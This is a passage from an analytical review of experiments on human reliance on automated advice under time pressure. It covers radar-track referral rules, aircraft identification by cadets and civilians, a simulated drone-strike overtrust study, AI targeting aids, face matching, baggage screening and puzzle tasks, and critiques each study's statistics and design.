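If a person can handle ten tracks properly, an obvious remedy for a heavier load is to let the machine label most tracks and pass on the rest. Many aids instead give the operator something more to look at. Vallières and colleagues tested one such aid with 51 students. It was a table beside the radar screen that logged every change in an aircraft's behaviour. The students had to classify up to ten aircraft at a time, rank the hostile ones by urgency and fire at them. Those with the table missed 14.9 per cent of the critical changes, against 13.2 per cent for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But students with the table rated the task as more mentally demanding, and hostile aircraft hit their ship significantly more often. They hardly looked at the table, and they more often looked at a changed aircraft without noticing the change. In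 a second experiment, with 39 other students, the table helped when spotting changes was the only task.

Kaza and colleagues' method instead takes tracks off the operator's screen. The machine first examines the whole batch and estimates the probability *p* that each track is hostile. Then it compares two penalties. In their experiment with people, the penalty was 8 for a false alarm, 12 for a miss, and zero for a correct label or a referral.

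1. *The machine decides.* If it says "hostile", it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is 8 × (1 − *p*). If it says "non-hostile", the expected cost is 12 × *p*. It picks the cheaper option. The two are equal when *p* is 0.4, so it calls anything above that hostile.
2. *The person decides.* The expected cost is 8 × (1 − *p*) × the person's false positive rate, plus 12 × *p* × the share of hostile tracks the person misses. Both rates depend on how many tracks the person has that round.
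3. *The index.* Subtract the person's cost from the machine's. The result, which Kaza and colleagues call the referral index, is the expected saving from handing over that track.

For a track with *p* = 0.4 and a person who has ten tracks or fewer and follows the tree perfectly, the machine's expected loss is 12 × 0.4 = 4.8. The person's is 8 × 0.6 × 0.046 + 12 × 0.4 × 0.13, or about 0.84. The index is the difference, 3.96, so the track is well worth handing to the person. The table repeats the calculation for two other tracks, and for a person with 15 tracks, using the capacity model's rates.

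| Machine's probability that the track is hostile | Cost if the machine decides | Index, person has up to 10 tracks | Index, person has 15 tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.17 | −1.05 |
| 0.40 | 4.80 | 3.96 | 2.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.64 | −2.09 |

Handing the person a track that is almost certainly harmless is barely worthwhile at a low load and does harm at a high load. The machine should keep the 0.90 track at both loads, because a person who misses 13 per cent of hostile tracks is more likely than the machine to get it wrong.

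For any given load, the machine should hand over the tracks with the highest indices. To find the best load, it adds up the indices of the tracks it would hand over at each possible load and picks the load with the largest total. Kaza and colleagues prove that this minimises the expected loss, given the person's two error rates at each load. The proof doesn't require a theory of how the person thinks.

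*Decision Referrals in Human-Automation Teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2021), an earlier version, gives the rule for a simple case. If hostile and harmless tracks are equally common, both kinds of error are equally serious and the person weighs evidence ideally, the machine should hand over the tracks whose probability of being hostile is closest to one half.

Under the capacity model, handing the operator more than ten tracks never helps. With an eleventh, one track is labelled by a coin flip, which has an expected loss equal to the average of the machine's two options, while the machine would have chosen the option with the lower loss. This result is partly an artefact of the coin flip, because a real system could keep its own provisional label on any track the operator didn't reach. Overloading the operator would then do much less harm, as long as the operator started with the tracks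 at the top of the list.

The method depends on two assumptions that are harder to accept. The first is that the person does not adjust for the machine having passed the track on, although operators would soon learn that they see only the doubtful ones. The second is that the person's error rates are the same for every track, including those that confuse the machine. But in the experiment, the machine used a simplified version of the volunteers' own tree, so both relied on some of the same data, and misleading values could mislead both.

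### Fourteen people and twelve batches

For the second experiment, Kaza and colleagues recruited 15 new volunteers and kept 14. They generated 12 batches of 30 tracks and divided each batch between machine and person in two ways, which gave 24 rounds, again of two minutes each. The "blind" policy handed over seven tracks chosen at random. The optimal policy used the index and rarely handed over more than nine. The machine's simpler tree had a true positive rate of 81 per cent and a false positive rate of 18 per cent, both worse than the rates for the volunteers' tree.

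The rates measured in the first experiment led the blind policy to choose seven tracks. Under the capacity model it should have chosen ten, because a person who follows the tree makes fewer errors of both kinds than the machine and does not get worse until the eleventh track. For seven to beat nine, the person's average advantage over the machine on each track must have shrunk by at least 22 per cent between those two loads. Performance was therefore already getting worse at loads the model treats as comfortable. This could be because slower people ran out of time at nine tracks or because people rushed their judgements.

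The optimal policy did far better than the other policy. A paired t-test comparing each participant's average cost under the two policies gave a statistic of 25.61. With 14 people, that means the average difference was nearly seven times its standard deviation across participants, an unusually consistent result.

The participants' results looked alike here because much of the result did not depend on the participants. The machine labelled 23 of the 30 tracks in each blind round and a similar number in the others. As Kaza and colleagues describe the procedure, every participant got the same 12 batches, so the machine's successes and mistakes were the same for all 14. If the blind policy happened to leave the machine with a set of tracks that it got wrong, those errors counted 14 times. The test shows that other people would probably get a similar result on these 12 batches. To generalise to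 new batches, the analysis would have to treat the batches as a sample too, and there were only 12. Kaza and colleagues also report that the optimal policy handed over 70 to 100 tracks in total, which seems inconsistent with their description, since a single fixed set of batches should give a single number.

The second test, labelled "worst-case", is described in a way that favours the optimal policy. Performance here is a cost, so a cautious comparison would subtract a standard deviation from the blind policy's average and add one to the optimal policy's. The paper describes the opposite, which widens the gap in the optimal policy's favour. This may be a writing error, since the t-statistic dropped to 4.99, as it might under a strict test, and elsewhere the paper speaks of maximising a cost that it plainly means to minimise. But as written, the test does not support the claim that the advantage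 survives a worst case.

Even so, the blind policy is unlikely to be better. It ignores what the machine knows about each track, so it is a weak baseline. In simulations with artificial operators, the optimal policy's cost was at least 15 per cent lower than the blind one's in each of 25 test problems. A third policy, which always handed over the same number of tracks but chose them by the index, did almost as well as the optimal one, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing the right tracks rather than from adjusting the load. This matters because Kaza and colleagues suspect that a changing load may itself be stressful. They did not test the fixed-load policy on people. They also did not compare the other two policies with the machine working alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the volunteers contributed.

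### Operators who get tired

Kaza's operator gets worse as a round fills up but starts the next one fresh, as the rest breaks were meant to ensure. Watches at sea, however, last for hours. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem "learning to defer". Their usual rule, a simpler relative of the referral index, is that the machine hands over a case if the person is more likely than the machine to get it right. They have recently begun to model people whose accuracy changes over time.

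*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person's accuracy as depending on how many cases they have already handled. Accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up, then falls. One example expert starts at 80 per cent correct, peaks at 95 and sinks towards 50. After the warm-up, each case handed over makes the person less reliable on later ones, so the machine has to take later cases into account. It may keep a moderately hard case to save the person for a harder one. Kaza's rule optimises one batch at a time, so it does not save the person for later batches. Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods for the same amount of human work.

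Their fatigue curve has a fixed shape. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, instead have the machine estimate the person's current reliability from whether recent answers were right. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at a workshop, whose rate of false alarms on healthy patients rose from 17 per cent in the early morning to 28 per cent in the late morning. This rise is larger than the one the capacity model predicts between 10 and 12 tracks.

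Both papers tested their methods on simulated experts, mostly classifying images, without a deadline. The method of Mou and colleagues also needs someone to check the person's answers afterwards. They tested it with feedback that was late, wrong or missing, as feedback to a radar crew often would be.

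## Identifying targets in seconds with an AI's advice

In Kaza's experiments, the machine and the person labelled different tracks. Many aids instead advise on the same target the person is judging, and the person must decide whether to trust the advice or their own judgement. Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Accidents supply examples of both over-reliance on automation and aversion to it, though few are clear-cut. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot missile system, which killed three people. Faults in the system's automated tracking and IFF contributed, as did the crews' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the *Vincennes* as a case of aversion,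 saying that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. But the consoles made it hard to see that the aircraft was climbing, so "rejected" may be too strong.

Both papers use the same experiment. Horowitz and Kahn ran it on the general public in 2022 and published the results in a journal in 2024. Kahn and colleagues repeated it in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

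### Friend or enemy, in ten seconds

The first study surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The two sides' aircraft differed in the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Everyone began with five practice rounds that had a clear picture, no time limit and immediate feedback.

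Ten test rounds followed. In each one, the participant had a few seconds to identify the aircraft. A "team member" then offered an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The team member varied in three ways:

- It was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm.
- It had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained.
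- Its advice was either right or wrong.

These make eight conditions. In the ninth, participants heard that the team could not get through, and their first answer was final. The computer assigned the conditions at random, so the well-tested and untested advisers were each right about half the time.

The main measure was switching, meaning that a person's final answer differed from their first. People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they got advice. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. People switched most often after advice from a human described as well tested, but when the adviser was described as still in training, they switched more often after advice from the AI.

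Switching also varied with experience of AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it. They estimate that the rate of switching answers on AI advice rose from 20 per cent at the bottom of the index to 25 per cent in the middle, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. On this account, novices distrust AI, people with a little experience trust it too much, and the experienced know when to check it.

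Switching is a loose measure of automation bias, however, because it also includes people who correct a mistake on good advice. In their appendix, Horowitz and Kahn count how often a switch on AI advice replaced a wrong answer with a right one rather than the reverse. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches were improvements at the lowest levels of AI background and nearly 70 per cent at higher levels. This is better evidence that experience helps people use advice well.

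Most participants could hardly do the task unaided. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5, and the standard deviation was 1.21, close to the 1.12 expected from pure guessing. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by taking advice, so it is harsh to call this "bias".

### Two time limits, two kinds of picture

Horowitz and Kahn varied the time limit and the quality of the picture together, as a single setting they called difficulty. Participants had ten seconds to identify the aircraft in the first five test rounds, which were easier. In the last five, they had seven seconds, and one of the three features was completely hidden instead of partly obscured.

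People switched three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Having less time could have caused this, but so could the hidden feature, or tiredness or boredom by the sixth round. All three changed together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. To do that, it would have needed to show some people clear pictures for seven seconds and poor ones for ten, and to shuffle the rounds. Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to test this. They regarded the effects of time limits and difficulty as well established and made no predictions about them.

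The time limit applied to the first identification, before any advice came. The papers give no limit for the final answer, when participants weighed the advice. A hurried first look may leave people less sure of themselves and so more willing to change their answers, but this is different from weighing advice in a hurry. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues described earlier, people with less time were less willing to change their minds.

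### The same test at West Point

Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22.

The cadets switched less often than the civilians, but the paper gives two sets of figures. According to its summary tables, cadets switched in 14 per cent of the rounds with advice and civilians in 23 per cent. In the discussion of results, the figures are 6.5 and 11.6 per cent.

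Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, could account for only part of it. The main regression in the 2023 paper includes about 10,000 such rounds and must have counted them as rounds without a switch, but doing the same here would lower the table's figures only to about 12 and 20 per cent. The lower figures are roughly half the higher ones for both groups, so one guess is that they count only some of the switches, such as those that followed wrong advice, but still divide by all the rounds. The higher figures are more likely to be the full rates, since they are similar in size to those in the earlier study. In both sets, the cadets switched about 60 per cent as often as the civilians.

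Describing the adviser as well tested had a clear effect only among the cadets. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, a statistically significant difference. Whether the adviser was an AI (6.5 per cent) or a human (6.1 per cent) made little difference to them. The civilians' switching barely changed with either description.

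Kahn and colleagues analysed accuracy only in the easier rounds, because the picture in the harder ones did not always contain enough information to determine the answer. The accuracy results therefore all come from rounds with the looser time limit. The last two rows of the table are estimates that assume half of the advice was right, as the design implies.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
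|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on wrong advice ("automation bias") | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not act on right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Share of wrong advice that people followed | about 18% | about 8% |
| Share of right advice that people did not act on | about 90% | about 89% |

After adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI, AI background, age and sex, Kahn and colleagues estimate that civilians followed wrong advice 18.2 per cent of the time and cadets 8.3 per cent. This difference in automation bias is fairly solid, although the cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes.

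The algorithm-aversion result is much shakier. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and that West Point's training had not reduced this reluctance. But it seems implausible that the cadets rejected 89 per cent of correct advice. It is more likely that most of them had already given the right answer and the advice confirmed it. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, which would be about 1,580 for the civilians and 520 for the cadets. If agreement counts as aversion, the 45 per cent is weak evidence of distrust of machines.

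The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. A comparison with how often people ignored correct advice from the human analyst would have helped. The experiment also could not capture the mistakes people make when an aid gives no advice.

### Better judgement of the AI, or better eyes for aircraft

Kahn and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, meaning closer to the level the system warranted. They credit military education and West Point's teaching about AI, but concede that they cannot prove this. The cadets' attitudes fit this interpretation. The cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians and saw more benefits in it, but were also more likely to call it dangerous. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by about seven percentage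 points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by 27 points.

The cadets' response to the adviser's training record is weaker support than it looks. Trusting a tested system more than an untested one makes sense when the label is honest, but in this experiment the label carried no information, so cadets who gave it weight gained no accuracy. A manufacturer's inflated test results could mislead them just as easily.

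A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft, so they had less reason to switch to the AI's answer even if they trusted it as much as the civilians did. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 per cent. Suppose everyone believes the adviser is right 70 per cent of the time. When it disagrees with a civilian who is right 52 per cent of the time, there is a 68 per cent chance that the adviser is right, so the civilian should switch. When it disagrees with a cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time, that chance is only 41 per cent, so the cadet should keep the original answer.

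Adjusting for practice scores was meant to deal with this, and the gap between the groups remained. But five practice rounds measure skill poorly. Among the matched civilians, the standard deviation of the practice scores was 25 percentage points, and luck alone would have produced 22. Because the scores reflect mostly luck, adjusting for them can't remove a real difference in skill.

The larger survey gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In it, each extra practice round a person got right went with about one percentage point less switching. The cadets got 1.25 more rounds right than the civilians, which, before correcting for luck, would explain little more than one point of the nine-point gap in the summary tables. About four fifths of the variation in the larger survey's practice scores was luck, which makes the link between skill and switching look far weaker than it is. After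 correction, skill could explain around six points of the gap. The correction assumes that luck is the only source of noise and that the cadets would follow the same trend as the public, so it shows only that skill could plausibly account for most of the difference in switching.

The two surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this does not matter much, because the aircraft task does not depend on knowing about technology and the average person's understanding of AI had changed little. They accept that some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background must reflect the spread of AI tools since 2022. Their regression is better evidence for their argument, since AI background had almost no relationship with following wrong advice after they controlled for group, skill and other factors. But the same result makes it harder to credit West Point's AI teaching, their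 preferred explanation, for the difference between the samples.

The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended an American academy and had volunteered through their course director, while the civilians came from nine countries and were answering a commercial survey. A bored respondent who clicks at random gets half of the practice rounds right and switches half the time, so a few dozen such people among the 702 would noticeably raise the civilians' rate of following bad advice. Testing the same cadets before and after a course on AI would remove most of these problems.

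### A robot that disagrees at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Their participants directed a simulated drone over 12 destinations. At each one, eight aerial photographs flashed by for 650 milliseconds each, about five seconds in all. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

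After the participant answered and rated their confidence, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, each half the time. The robot had described itself as fallible, but participants did not know its responses were random. The participant then answered again, heard the robot's reaction, and chose between firing a missile and withdrawing.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 US adults, online |
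| First identification right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identification right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer. The robot's design made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one projected on a screen. In the second, when the robot disagreed, people reversed their answers 68 per cent of the time for a humanoid that talked and gestured, and 65 per cent for a machine that gave its verdicts in a text box.

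Accuracy fell by 18 points in the first experiment and 24 in the second, but only in the half of the rounds where the robot disagreed. Over all 12 rounds, the falls average about 9 and 12 points. The second experiment's figures do not quite fit together. Holbrook and colleagues report that people who had been right at first were less likely to reverse. If so, with 65 per cent right at first and 67 per cent reversing, accuracy could not have dropped below about 45 per cent, yet a 24-point fall would put it at 41. Either the first answers happened to be better in the rounds where the robot disagreed, or one of the figures is wrong.

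Holbrook and colleagues call the behaviour overtrust, since the participants might have inferred from the constant disagreement that the robot was faulty. But twelve rounds gave them little evidence of a fault. In about one run out of six, a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would by chance have disagreed at least six times with a person who was right 72 per cent of the time. The participants never learned whether their answers were correct, their confidence in their first answers averaged only about 55 out of 100, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is reasonable to defer to a partner one believes is better, but their belief was mistaken and nothing in the task could correct it.

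This also helps to explain why the reversal rates are much higher than at West Point. In the drone task, participants had only an uncertain memory of the evidence by the time the robot gave its advice, whereas participants in the easier aircraft rounds could check the picture against a guide. The two measures also use different denominators. Advice in the aircraft study disagreed with the participant only about half the time, so the civilians' 23 per cent could correspond to as much as 46 per cent of the disagreements.

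To make the decision feel grave, Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike does. They told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so that participants could not avoid harm by always withdrawing. Participants said they took the task seriously. They were less willing to change an identification from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. They suggest that people might therefore resist bad advice to attack more than bad advice to hold fire.

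The researchers acknowledge that the task was not meant to resemble military targeting and was "not particularly stressful". They want tests with soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff in more realistic settings. Because every participant heard the same grim story, the experiments cannot show whether high stakes made people more or less deferential to the AI than low stakes would have.

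The brief exposure limited the evidence participants saw, but the final photograph stayed up for as long as they wanted to think, so they were not under time pressure in the sense used here. The result may still carry over to hurried operators who get only a glimpse of a target. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see an AI's advice. However, their participants had already committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and most still abandoned that answer.

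### When the question is whether to strike

The largest military study on the subject found the opposite. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. In that account, more detailed information closed the gap, but the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, says only that explanations reduced the aversion.

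Because this design compares a machine with a human source, it fits the definition of algorithm aversion better than the West Point measure does, but it is less informative about automation bias. Officers who approved 95 of 100 human recommendations and 90 of 100 AI recommendations would show aversion on this measure while still approving nearly everything. Only deliberately wrong recommendations would show whether officers check the advice, and neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions any. Neither mentions a time limit.

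Whether people defer to an AI may also depend on the kind of question. Identifying a tapered wing is a matter of perception, and people readily believe that a computer sees better than they do, but whether a strike is worth the civilian deaths is a moral question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study in which either a robot or a human advised people on a military dilemma, participants often doubted that the robot should be giving advice at all. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. People may therefore defer to an AI about what a target is and resist its advice about whether to attack, but that resistance would offer little protection if the decision to attack depended on the AI's identification.

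### Orders that nobody scored

Neither the aircraft studies nor the drone experiments measured compliance with rules of engagement. Participants in the aircraft task labeled each aircraft but did not decide whether to fire. Participants in the drone task were told only to kill enemies and spare allies, with no warning to give and no second source to consult. The hardest aircraft rounds came close to testing compliance. One of the three features was hidden, so an operator whose orders required positive identification should have declined to label the aircraft, but participants could only answer friend or enemy.

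Rules of engagement also affect how much an aid's errors matter. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a commenter on Schneier's post, cites reports that Israeli operators approved suggestions from Lavender, an AI system for identifying suspected fighters in Gaza, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They blame commanders for accepting too low a level of confidence before treating someone as a target, which they describe as a matter of Israel's rules of engagement. An operator who followed those rules exactly, without any automation bias, would have approved the same mistaken strikes.

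Shereshevsky worries that AI could lead to far more destruction even if every strike is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require them, and armies have always left many legitimate targets alone, partly because they couldn't find or reach them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. Staff using the AI system could check each target, break no rule and still approve far more destruction. Shereshevsky says this part of the argument is theoretical. The essay considers presuming an AI-assisted strike unlawful when the expected harm to civilians passes a fixed threshold. Experimenters could easily score compliance with such a rule by checking whether each approved strike exceeded the threshold.

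## Experiments that shorten the deadline: face matching, baggage screening and driving

In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, the rounds with less time also had a hidden feature, so nobody can tell which change made people switch more. Civilian researchers have run experiments that change the time limit but keep the material comparable. Their participants compared faces, looked for weapons in X-rayed bags, solved puzzles or decided whether to overtake. The limit usually applied to one item at a time, so these studies varied time pressure rather than threat tempo. They measured decision quality, and some also measured response time, but none gave participants rules of engagement.

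### Two, five or ten seconds to compare two faces

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people in the United States whether two photographs showed the same person. Each participant judged 78 pairs, a third of them shown for two seconds, a third for five and a third for ten. Participants answered, saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system, and then answered again. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. It got six pairs wrong, two at each viewing time.

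The limit applied only to looking, and participants could take as long as they liked over both answers. Without a limit, people usually answer such questions in five or six seconds, so ten seconds hardly hurries anyone. The unaided figures below are calculated from the averages over the two answers that Hua and colleagues published.

| Time to look | Right before seeing the system's verdict | Right after seeing it | Pairs on which people changed their answer |
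|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

Cutting the time from ten seconds to two lowered people's scores by 4.8 points without the system and 2.2 points with it, so the system made up for some of the lost time. But at every time limit they scored far below the 92.3 per cent they would have reached by copying its answers.

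By a rough reckoning from the published counts, person and system disagreed on about a third of the pairs, and the system was right in about nine out of ten of those disagreements. People deferred to the system in about half of them. Out of 100 pairs, they kept a wrong answer when the system was right on about 15, and they caught about two of the system's eight mistakes, which lowers the score from the system's 92 to 79. If they had deferred in 60 per cent of the disagreements, they would have scored only about 81. People can therefore rely more on an aid and still score well below it, because they match it only if they defer nearly every time or know when it is wrong.

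Participants were poor judges of that. When they said they were "definitely" right, they were right 74 per cent of the time. They changed those answers on about 7 per cent of the pairs, whether or not the system's verdict was correct.

People changed their answers more often when they had less time, which Hua and colleagues interpret as greater reliance. They also point out that hurried people make more mistakes and so have more disagreements to resolve. By the same rough estimate, people gave way in a little under half of the disagreements at ten seconds and in about half at two seconds. The increase in disagreements accounts for at least half of the rise in changed answers.

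More worryingly, hurried people may accept more of the system's mistakes. On the pairs the system got wrong, its verdict cut people's accuracy by 44 per cent of its earlier level at two seconds, 45 per cent at five and 31 per cent at ten. The difference between time limits was not statistically significant, but the system made only two mistakes per person at each limit, so the test had little power. An earlier experiment by Hua and colleagues with easier faces pointed the same way, also without reaching significance, and they then chose a harder set.

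### Looking for a knife with an aid no better than the screener

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to decide whether an X-rayed bag held a gun or a knife. Half of the bags held one. The whole image appeared for a fifth of a second and then went grey. Participants then explored it by moving a small window with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each bag they had searched.

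People screening bags were right 90.4 per cent of the time with ten seconds and 83.7 per cent with five. Accuracy fell by 9.4 points on bags with a weapon and by 4.0 points on bags without one. Together with the reported averages, these drops imply that misses rose from about 6 to about 15 per cent and false alarms from 13.5 to 17.5 per cent. Hurried people searched faster, but on bags without a weapon they stopped after seeing less. They became worse at telling the two kinds of bag apart and needed more evidence before calling a bag dangerous. A hurried air-defence crew might instead be expected to need less evidence and call more tracks hostile.

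The scoring explains some of this. If a participant did not answer in time, the image counted as "no weapon", so a time-out was a miss on a dangerous bag and a correct answer on a harmless one. Participants knew this. Time-outs were probably common, because about 87 per cent of the images counted as correct, but the analysis of response times, which kept only correct answers that people had actually given, covered 74 per cent. Kaza's radar experiment had the same problem, because a coin toss labelled unfinished tracks. At an airport, by contrast, a screener who can't decide can have the bag opened.

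Seventy per cent of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. People given ten seconds found weapons equally well wherever they were, while people given five seconds did 4.8 points better when the weapon was in the usual quarter. Relying on habit is a sensible way to search in a hurry, unless an opponent has learned the habit and can put weapons elsewhere.

For half of the images, an aid gave a red or green signal before the search began. It was right 85 per cent of the time. People scored 88.3 per cent on average working alone and 86.3 per cent with the aid, a small but significant loss. The aid was less accurate than the people using it. In every 60 bags it gave eight false alarms and missed one weapon. People repeated some of these false alarms. With the aid, they wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of the harmless bags instead of about 13, and they missed as many weapons as they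 did alone.

A green signal was right about 96 per cent of the time and a red one only 78 per cent, so hurried screeners could have used the aid better by concentrating on the bags it marked red. But the participants got no feedback on individual images from which to learn this. The aid was also about as accurate as people given five seconds, so even copying it would have gained them little. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people depended on the aid more under time pressure.

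In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search simulated medical images. According to Hua and colleagues' summary of that work, time pressure hurt the performance of people working alone, and a highly reliable aid reduced the harm. People with the aid also searched less of the image under time pressure, which is a problem when the aid is wrong.

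### Advice before or after one's own answer

Designers of an aid can choose when it gives advice as well as how good that advice is. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested this with logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicine to sick aliens using a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. With half marks for second-best answers, the AI scored 70 out of 100.

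In their larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with timers on the screen and some without. The timers showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when it passed, but people could keep working. The last two columns of the table show how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

| Kind of help | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Followed poor advice, no timer | Followed poor advice, timer |
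|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 51 | 86 | 44 | | |
| Advice first | 77 | 74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79 | 76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Without a timer, people did about equally well whether they saw the AI's advice before or after answering. With a timer, those who saw the advice first took a quarter less time per puzzle and scored almost the same. At those speeds, they would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, against 22 for people who answered first. Under time pressure, showing the advice first is the better design if speed matters and an occasional bad answer is tolerable, but the worse one if the AI's errors are the main danger, because people who saw the advice first followed wrong advice much more often.

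The best form of help also depended on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split participants by how often they followed poor advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who often followed it scored 55 per cent when the advice came first and 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing it. Those who seldom followed it scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. This comparison was exploratory and used only the people who had received a random mix of help. But those who over-relied on the advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. Personality questionnaires predicted over-reliance only weakly, so a designer would have to learn an operator's habits by watching them work.

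In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. People who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it was gone. Experiments that test everyone both with and without a timer may therefore understate the effect of time pressure. The result also suggests that a crew's habits from a raid could last into the quiet hours after it.

Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time for a first answer from the time for reconsidering it. According to Swaroop and colleagues, less time to reconsider usually made people rely on the AI less, but less time for the first answer did not consistently make them rely on it more.

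Experts also relied more on an AI under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) had 28 pathology professionals estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), the experts scored 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The AI led them from a correct judgement to a wrong one in about 7 per cent of cases, with or without the countdown. Those errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19. This difference may be due to chance, because there were only 19 such cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. More experienced people relied on the AI less.

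Two papers cite the same 2022 baggage study by Rieger and Manzey for different findings. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as a case of people relying less on an aid when time was short. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, cite it for people agreeing with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Both can be true if people rely on an aid less overall but still accept many of its errors. Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, in which people assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions and could accept or reject automated advice. Participants caught fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

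### Half a second at the wheel

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, tested much shorter deadlines. In a driving simulator on a computer screen, 54 people heard a suggestion from an automated car and pressed one of two keys to decide whether to avoid a possible collision, whether to overtake, or which of two routes to take. They had 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to respond. The car told them it was 90 per cent accurate.

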